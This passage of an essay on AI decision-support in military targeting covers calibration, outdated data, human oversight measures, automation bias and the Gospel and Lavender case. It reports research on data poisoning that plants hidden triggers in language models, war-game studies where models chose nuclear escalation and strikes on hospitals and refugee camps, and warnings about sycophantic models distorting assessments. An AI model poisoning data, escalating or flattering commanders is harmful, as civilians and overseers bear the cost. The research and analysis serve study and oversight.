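The usual fixes for overconfidence did not work. Scaling down every confidence score by a factor fitted on clear images left the models overconfident under cloud, and so did averaging several models. A method with a built-in estimate of uncertainty roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot catch errors a model makes confidently.

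Two of their results should worry anyone buying such a system. The models' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, so a buyer who picks the model that is best calibrated on clear images learns little about its calibration in bad weather. Models trained on satellite images also became more overconfident than models trained on ordinary photographs, despite their more specialized training. The clouds were artificial and the tasks civilian, so the percentages do not apply to military software. But smoke, camouflage and new types of vehicle are normal in war, and none of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that the team reviewed reported any measure of calibration.

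#### Outdated data

Old records cause a different failure, because the model may have worked correctly when the entry was made. Suppose a database lists a building as military with 95% confidence, and one building in fifty changes use each year. After ten years, the chance that the building is still military is about 78%, but the entry still reads 95%. At Minab the entry was older than that, and the new fence and playing field made a change of use far more likely than the general rate would suggest. A system can be programmed to lower its confidence as data ages and to request a new image, but only if it receives the date of the last check.

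#### Poisoned data

Enemies may try to mislead a decision-support system. They can tamper with the data a model learns from, which engineers call poisoning, or deceive a finished system with decoys and false radio traffic. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models behaved normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. A targeting system with a subtler trigger could pass every ordinary test.

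Deception also makes a calibration figure less reliable. A 10% error rate applies to a certain mix of cases. An enemy who learns which cases the system gets wrong will create more of them, for instance by parking launchers under the type of roof the system labels as a market. The actual error rate may then be far higher than 10%, even though the model has not changed.

### Why a perfect estimate does not settle whether harm is excessive

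Even if a system had none of these faults and its estimate of 2.0 expected deaths per strike were exactly right, the commander would still need to judge the military advantage, the other side of the proportionality comparison. Data about blast radius can't measure that advantage. Two deaths might be clearly excessive for destroying an empty truck, but not for stopping a launcher that is about to fire on a city.

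An average can also hide legal differences between strikes. In the example, 2.0 deaths per strike means a one-in-four chance of killing eight people who have nothing to do with the war. A strike on a real weapons store that is certain to kill two people nearby has the same average. But a one-in-four chance that the site is civilian raises a question about distinction, which comes before proportionality. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a building such as a house or school is not in military use. A program that combined this doubt with the expected deaths in a single casualty figure would hide the uncertainty about the site's status, which a lawyer should consider first.

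Armies use numerical limits on expected civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the American "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. For urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure was 35. These limits varied with the campaign and did not determine whether a strike was lawful. A system could therefore apply such a limit perfectly without assessing whether the expected deaths from a strike below it were too many.

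Developers could train a system to imitate the proportionality judgements of experienced commanders and lawyers. The system might predict their judgements quite well, but it would inherit their disagreements and mistakes, and its accuracy would measure how often it agreed with them, not whether the judgements were right.

### Petrov and the missiles that were not there

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

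The sensors had detected bright flashes, but the system misidentified their cause. Petrov had relevant information that nobody had built into the system. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since launching only five would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in reply. He also knew that the satellite system was new and distrusted it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although it could not yet have seen missiles beyond the horizon.

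The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack in any given hour was one in a million, and that the system never missed an attack but raised a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. In a million hours it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so only about 1% of alarms would be real, however clear the signal. If only one real attack in a hundred would start with so few missiles, and false alarms usually looked like this one, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about one in 10,000.

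The one-in-a-million figure is poorly supported because there had never been a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union from which to calculate it. September 1983 was also an unusually dangerous month. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Calibration requires many similar cases, and there may be none for the most important decisions.

Petrov later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess. If so, he may have done better than the machine at weighing the two possible mistakes, even though his estimate of the probability did not set him apart. His superiors might start a nuclear war if he reported a false alarm as real, whereas they would lose some minutes before radar showed the missiles if he dismissed a real attack.

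Engineers could program most of this reasoning. A warning system can compare the size of an apparent attack with what planners expect, wait for radar confirmation, and lower its confidence when the sun is at an angle that can cause false alarms. But someone has to anticipate the problem with the sun's angle beforehand, whereas Petrov could doubt the warning without knowing what was wrong with it.

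People tell this story because he was right, but an officer who doubts the machine is not always more accurate than it is. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

### Language models in simulated wars

Today's language models could in principle flag the same reasons for doubt that Petrov had, because their training data covers first strikes, faulty sensors and Petrov himself. Researchers have used simulated conflicts to test how models use this information.

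The first influential experiments date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary nations, and all five escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions. It adds that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game about the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

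#### Choosing civilian targets

Drinkall adapted Rivera's design in October 2025 to test whether models would pick targets that the law protects. In each run, one model played all six nations in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30. The actions included diplomacy and strikes on military sites, sites with both military and civilian uses, such as railway stations, and purely civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each completed 30 runs, divided among three regions of the world.

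All three models attacked civilian sites. Llama 3.1 did so at least once in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The averages were 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run. A full run contains 252 choices, so Llama, which had the highest average, chose a civilian strike about once in every 70 choices. A staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital or a refugee camp that often would soon be dismissed.

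To compare the harm, Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or mixed-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 and a residential area as 221. The average per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since the values were fixed, the models must have shifted towards types of target with higher expected deaths as the war went on.

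The models seem to have given the deaths too little weight rather than underestimated them, since a model that picks a refugee camp from a list is unlikely to have mistaken it for a barracks. But half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and no human players were given the same list for comparison.

#### Forecasts and self-doubt in a nuclear crisis

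*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models' forecasts as well as their choices. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities, predicted the opponent's next move, then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that the models did not see.

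At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulates accidents raised its move to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The forecasts were often good. Claude's missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. A limited nuclear strike counted as 450, so an error of 85 points would usually be too small to be the difference between diplomacy and nuclear war. The occasional large underestimates matter more, because in a crisis those are the cases in which a leader expects a threat and is attacked instead. Between 6% and 11% of forecasts, depending on the model, were at least 200 points below the opponent's actual move.

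The models also commented on their own weaknesses, sometimes accurately. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened the other side's cities with nuclear weapons. Stating a doubt is of little use if it doesn't affect the decision that follows. A system that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold is crude, but it does better by this standard because it at least doesn't answer when its confidence is low.

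GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne takes this as a warning that a model can pass a safety test under one set of conditions and fail under another. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including one about a regime fighting for survival, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

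The rules of the game were also partly to blame for the escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Escalation was a reasonable strategy for a model that took these rules at face value, so the results partly measure how well the models identified what the game rewarded.

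Payne's earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Models facing geopolitical dilemmas could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. As people tend to do, they took more risks when the choice was described in terms of losses, but they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. Both the models and the rules differed from those in his later work, and a few months of model development seems unlikely to explain a shift from almost never escalating to taking nuclear risks.

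#### Different answers to the same question

A model that assesses risk should give the same assessment when asked again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts at CSIS wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them concerning escalation in a crisis. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in a different order each time.

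In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They recommended threats much more often, and the combined rate of use and threats ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. But a model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks once would not see that another run might have produced a different recommendation.

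Asking the system the same question several times and reporting how its answers split would give the commander a rough measure of uncertainty, but not of accuracy. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and good advice may differ between them. That is a fair point, but a user would need to know whether the answers reflected North Korean doctrine or the tone of newspaper articles about North Korea.

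#### The weight of the dead in English and Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to isolating how much weight a model gives to harm. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons facing an enemy that had none. The instructions specified that a launch would win at once and that nobody could retaliate, so the models had no probability to estimate. The instructions never mentioned civilians. Each model answered 30 times per scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

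Given the same facts in English and Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs when its side was already winning easily. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese runs. In Japanese, the model tended to mention the human cost unprompted, for instance by writing about millions of lives. In English, it also launched less often when it used moral language. In the scenario where it was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 English runs that contained such language and in 11 of the 17 that did not.

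The language of reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In a separate test of the same scenario, telling Claude to reason in Japanese about an English question cut launches from 93% to 37%. The 93% is odd, because Claude had launched in only 40% of the English runs when it wasn't told which language to reason in. Five of the nine models showed no such effect because they launched most of the time in every language. GPT-5.2's launch rate never fell below 93%.

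If these effects carried over to real advice, American and Japanese officers who gave the same facts to the same model could receive opposite recommendations. The model's estimates could be identical for both officers, so neither would see an error in the numbers. However, Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Many people would launch a missile in a game even though they would never launch a real one.

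### From simulations to fielded systems

Simulations are useful for showing that a failure is possible. Given Drinkall's results, a supplier cannot assume that a general-purpose model will leave hospitals off a target list. Simulations also allow fair comparisons, since every model faces the same situation, and they can reveal when a model's choices change because of things that should not matter, such as the order of the options. An army could run the same checks on its own system before accepting it.

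These experiments cannot show how often a fielded system would fail. A military version may have extra training, classified documents, different instructions and filters that remove protected sites from the model's input. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each configured system separately, because it may behave differently from the underlying model. It could fail more often or less often. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, which is why the experiment used a game. Refusal is a kind of abstention, and an army that finds it inconvenient may ask the supplier to remove it.

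Most of these experiments also have the model make a leader's decisions. A decision-support system has a narrower job, such as ranking vehicles or estimating casualties, and a human can reject its answer. Performance in a crisis game may not predict performance on these narrower tasks. For example, a model that makes poor decisions in a simulated nuclear war may still read radar reports well, while a model that behaves well in the simulation can misread a satellite image taken through cloud.

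The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios that Jensen's team used and judged them valid, but neither that team nor Drinkall collected human answers to compare with the models'. Jensen and colleagues note that even experts can disagree starkly. Without human answers, it is impossible to tell whether agreement on 43% of questions is worse than a commander would achieve if asked the same questions on five different days.

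An army could get better evidence about a system's estimates of probability and harm by recording what the system predicted for each strike, sending people or drones to find out what was actually there, and calculating the Brier score. People would still disagree about how much weight the system should give to civilian lives, but officers could find out how much it does give by changing the expected number of deaths and noting when the recommendation changes.

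## How much of the decision remains with the commander

Defenders of decision-support systems argue that the software does not have to meet either condition itself. It cannot bear responsibility and may assess risk badly, but a human commander bears the responsibility and assesses the risk. The People's Liberation Army Daily relies on this argument, as do governments that promise to keep a human "in the loop".

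How much of the decision remains with the commander depends on what the commander adds to the system's recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, half to strike and half to hold fire, and 100 of them are wrong. Three commanders each review the full set, and each formally makes 1,000 decisions. The first overrules 80 of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones, and so supplies much of the judgement the system lacked. The second overrules 100 at random, which corrects about ten mistakes and introduces about 90 new ones. The third approves everything.

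### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on the human's part. They use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the action the human chooses. An observer who sees only Y may still be unsure what X will be, and Douer and Meyer attribute that remaining uncertainty to the human:

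Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the action, meaning how uncertain an observer is about it before seeing anything, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of action x, and the sum runs over all possible actions. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the joint uncertainty about the action and the recommendation minus the uncertainty about the recommendation alone. The result ranges from 0, when the recommendation determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of the recommendation.

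Take a machine that recommends striking half the time and an operator who departs from its advice at random in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction:

1. The operator strikes half the time overall, so H(X) is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss.
2. An observer who knows the recommendation expects the operator to follow it 95% of the time. H(X|Y) is therefore −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.
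3. The human share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29.

If the operator departs from the advice in 20% of cases, the share of uncertainty is about 0.72. At 1%, it is about 0.08. A share of 0.29 means that the operator changed 5% of the decisions, not 29%.

The measure also does not reflect whether the departures were wise. If the first two commanders above overrule both kinds of recommendation equally often, they both score 0.47, although one has good judgment and the other does no better than chance. A commander who checks every recommendation against separate drone footage and finds the machine right every time scores 0, the same as the one who never checks.

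An army using the measure could also mislead itself by choosing the wrong data. Suppose a system nominates one building in 100, and an officer approves 95% of the nominations and never strikes anything else. Across all the buildings, the officer's share is about 0.04. If the army analyses only the nominations, Y never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty and the share comes out as 1. The calculation has to include the buildings the system passed over, because passing them over was part of the system's influence.

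Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets while a human, who has some separate evidence, makes the final choice. They assumed that the human is ideally rational and knows how good the machine is. The human share depends mostly on how the machine's sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from everything else, compares with the human's. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. When both are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60%. When both are equally poor, it is between 60% and 80%, because poor advice is hardly worth using.

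The human share also rises when the human and the machine weigh mistakes differently. In one case, where the machine was three times as sensitive as the human, the human share was under 10% when both used similar thresholds for calling something a target, but between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed more than tenfold. A commander who cares much more about sparing civilians than the system's designers did has good reason to overrule the system, even if it is more sensitive.

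When time is no constraint, the model assigns the same share of the decision to a human who must authorise each attack as to one who can only stop it. This result is awkward for governments that distinguish between the two.

### Testing the measure on students

A follow-up study, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), compared real people with the ideal one. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors at a factory. They saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer, while a red or green signal showed a classification system's result. The researchers made the task hard for half the students by increasing the overlap in length between defective and intact rectangles. Each student worked with an accurate system and a less accurate one.

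In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two accurate systems. One weighted mistakes the same way as the students' scoring rules. The other was tuned so strongly toward catching defects that only about half of its red signals were correct.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Observed human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
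| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

Across the six groups, the correlation between predicted and observed averages was 0.98. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In both experiments, the prediction was off by more than 30 points for students who were bad at the task and had an accurate system to help them.

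Those students overrated their own ability and would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the signal. A larger human share in the decision meant more mistakes here, so a rule requiring commanders to have some minimum influence could make targeting worse if it didn't also address their ability to judge.

Afterwards the students rated how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed. The correlation between their actual share and their sense of their own contribution was 0.94, again across six averages. But their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. They also thought that another person in their position would be less responsible with the accurate system than with the poor one. Rejecting rectangles is very different from approving an air strike, but if officers react the same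 way, praise for a system's accuracy may weaken their sense of responsibility even if they overrule it as often as before.

### Why influence is not blame

Douer and Meyer measure only causal responsibility. Their measure averages over many decisions, and they say it cannot determine fault for a single past event.

A court would get strange results if it used the formula to assign blame. An officer who has an hour to check each nomination but spends it on the phone has a share of the decision close to zero, but only through neglect, which is a reason for blame. The share is also close to zero for an officer who has five seconds and no second source, though blaming that officer would be unfair. To tell the two cases apart, an inquiry must establish what each officer could have done, which the formula leaves out.

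*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that the public blames drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone.

The measure is more useful before anything goes wrong. If tests show that operators of a new system have a share of 0.03, the army should not tell parliament that those operators are the safeguard.

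### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the largest experiment on it in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds. Most participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

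People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was 20% among those with the least background, 25% among those around the middle, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence.

Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the 23% is not an error rate. The experiment only partly shows whether people switched when they should have. Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, the accuracy of their use of advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

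In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 future officers, cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%.

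This is the best evidence that military users may be less gullible than critics fear. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. But the cadets were much better at the task from the start. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. A gap remains after statistical adjustment for this difference, but the analysis cannot show that training caused it. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

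The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to switch to a correct AI answer in about 45% of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. This opposite fault, algorithm aversion, can also kill people, as it did when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded what their own system had recorded about an airliner and shot it down.

Other experiments suggest that people easily give up their own judgments when a machine disagrees. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation identified people as enemy fighters or civilians, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them. Participants reversed their identifications even though the robot disagreed at random. The robot's physical presence did not affect their trust, and a more humanlike appearance had only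 a modest effect.

What people say about machines can differ from how they act with them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants questioned the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but an army should not treat an officer's stated scepticism as evidence of how that officer will act.

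Part of the explanation may be social. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, suggests that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with an automated system, much as they do when they share it with colleagues. If so, promising that a human is responsible may conflict with promising that a machine will help.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most disputed real case is Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day.

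Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90% were correct.

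If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. That rate is uncertain because it depends on who counts as a member of an armed group, and the officers said this definition shifted. The 20-second figure is also uncertain because it comes from recollection rather than a log.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

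Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

The conflict is partly about facts that outsiders cannot check. A rule requiring independent examination does not show that analysts carried one out, and six anonymous officers may not have seen how other units worked. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would settle much of the conflict, but the military has not published any.

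Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the human decision rests with whoever sets the confidence threshold, not with the reviewer. That person decides how many names go on the list and roughly how many of them will be wrong. Lowering the threshold slightly might add thousands of people, more than a careful analyst could remove in months. Setting it is a human judgement about risk, and somebody can answer for it. But the person who sets it is choosing an error rate and never considers whether a particular man belongs on the list.

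Reviews might become this short because there are so many names to check. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, but would need about 770 shifts at ten minutes per name.

### Speed, volume and fatigue

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

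The pace in Iran made this worry reasonable. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure exaggerates the pressure on any individual, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before. The error behind the Minab strike had been in a database for years, so a slower first day would have helped only if someone had used the time to look at a new image.

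Laboratory studies support part of the witnesses' case. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searching baggage images were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, mostly because they missed more of the items that were present. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%), so the aid did not make up for the loss.

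*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* is more relevant to the question of review. Participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system, and relied on it more when they had less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The low-pressure result may be more important, because it shows that even people with enough time often failed to catch the system's mistakes.

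*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a test of software that pointed operators to possible undersea threats. The software did not improve detection when operators were alert. With it, detection did not get worse as they tired. However, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a night shift may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion, even though one would be more useful then.

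Better software does not remove these problems and may worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 1% of nominations are wrong and an analyst reviews 40 a day, a wrong one appears about every two and a half days, and the analyst sees so many correct ones in between that he or she comes to see checking as pointless.

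### Losing the ability to disagree

To overrule a machine, a commander has to know what a good decision would look like without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the daily practice that gives operators this knowledge, even though they still have to step in when something unusual happens.

The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found a growth in about 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

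People can also learn a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with advice from a system that made a consistent mistake. They kept making the same mistake after the system was removed, and extended it to ambiguous images. A young analyst who has only ever seen targets through one system's rankings might pick up its biases in the same way, and then confirm its errors in good faith. An inquiry could mistake the agreement between analyst and system for corroboration.

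Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on targeting staff. An army could run one cheaply by having analysts work through old cases without the software every few months and checking whether their accuracy declines.

### What control requires besides time

Meaningful human control is human involvement with enough information, time and authority to determine the outcome, not only to approve it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer criticize the different and sometimes contradictory ways people interpret it. They propose, as a minimum test, that the human must have some causal responsibility for the outcome. A commander who overrules the system at random would pass this test, so it can identify missing control but cannot confirm that the control is good. A commander needs time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and training.

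#### Independent information

Douer and Meyer describe an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon to fire whenever a light comes on. The operator has nothing to think about, however much time is available. In their model, people contribute significantly only when they know something the machine does not or can do something better than it can. A second screen that draws on the same database adds nothing, but a drone feed or a phone call to someone who knows the town might help.

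More information about a system's reasoning can help, depending on the type. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested people who managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. They used the advice more accurately when they were shown more about its basis, but showing them how confident the system was did not improve accuracy, speed or workload. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may therefore not help if officers do not act on it. The researchers suggest that such scores may be more useful to people who are busy with another task at the same time, as people in most headquarters are.

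Software that gives officers information without a recommendation may not improve their judgement, at least where the recommendations would usually be good. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found that recommendations made people's decisions both faster and more accurate in a similar task. Participants seemed to study the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one.

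Officers could also record their own view before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* starts from the hypothesis that this makes people less likely to go along with a wrong assessment. Participants in the aircraft experiments already did this, and some still abandoned correct answers, so it is at most a partial remedy. The experiments may therefore understate the problem in targeting, where an analyst usually first sees a building after it has been nominated as a target.

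#### Authority to refuse

If an officer must approve every recommendation, the recommendation determines the action and the human share of the decision is zero by definition. Few armies would write such a rule, but pressure can have the same effect. Officers told Abraham that their superiors constantly demanded more targets. Douer and Meyer use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for having a duty without the power to carry it out.

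Experiments have produced much less evidence on authority than on time or information, because volunteers in a laboratory can refuse a recommendation without consequences. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army instructs its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, staff who obey will repeat its errors without being biased, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction. Training the staff to be sceptical would not solve this. They would need permission to delay a strike or send a nomination back, and some confidence that doing so would not damage their careers.

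#### Training

The West Point results are encouraging about training, but they come from students in their early twenties who had just spent a year on a campus with the official theme "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may do better or worse.

In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, so a short course might lead a complete novice to rely on it more. This is speculative, because the study compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned. Still, the finding suggests that an army should test officers after a course by giving them some wrong recommendations, and not assume that familiarity has made them careful.

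Learning to question recommendations also does not prevent errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. The aircraft experiments tested errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, but could not test errors of omission. A well-trained officer may ask good questions about every nomination on the screen and still not think of the clinic next door, because it does not appear on the screen.

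## The case for and against restricting these systems

The argument for restriction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that shapes a decision to use force should be able to answer for its part in the decision and to assess what may go wrong.
2. Decision-support systems shape such decisions.
3. They cannot do both well enough.
4. So armed forces should keep these systems out of such decisions or limit their role in them.

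The second premise is the easiest to defend. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an article by Elise Annett and James Giordano, who call AI systems "epistemic actors" because the systems determine which data count and which options reach the commander. The third premise is true of today's language models, whose stated reasons may not be their actual ones. A narrow program may assess a narrow risk very well, but it cannot be held accountable.

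Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Supporters can point out that no commander would keep a staff officer who could not explain his advice or say how sure he was of it. Opponents can reply that commanders also rely on many things besides staff officers, and that these need not meet the same standard.

### Who has argued for it

Chinese military writers have defended parts of this argument, usually with a milder conclusion. On New Year's Eve 2024, an article in the People's Liberation Army Daily argued that AI cannot replace human decisions on the battlefield because it lacks self-awareness. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article called for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment, ensuring accountability". The People's Liberation Army Daily later warned about sycophancy, the tendency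 of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports the newspaper's concern that a model may distort an assessment to support a choice the commander has already made.

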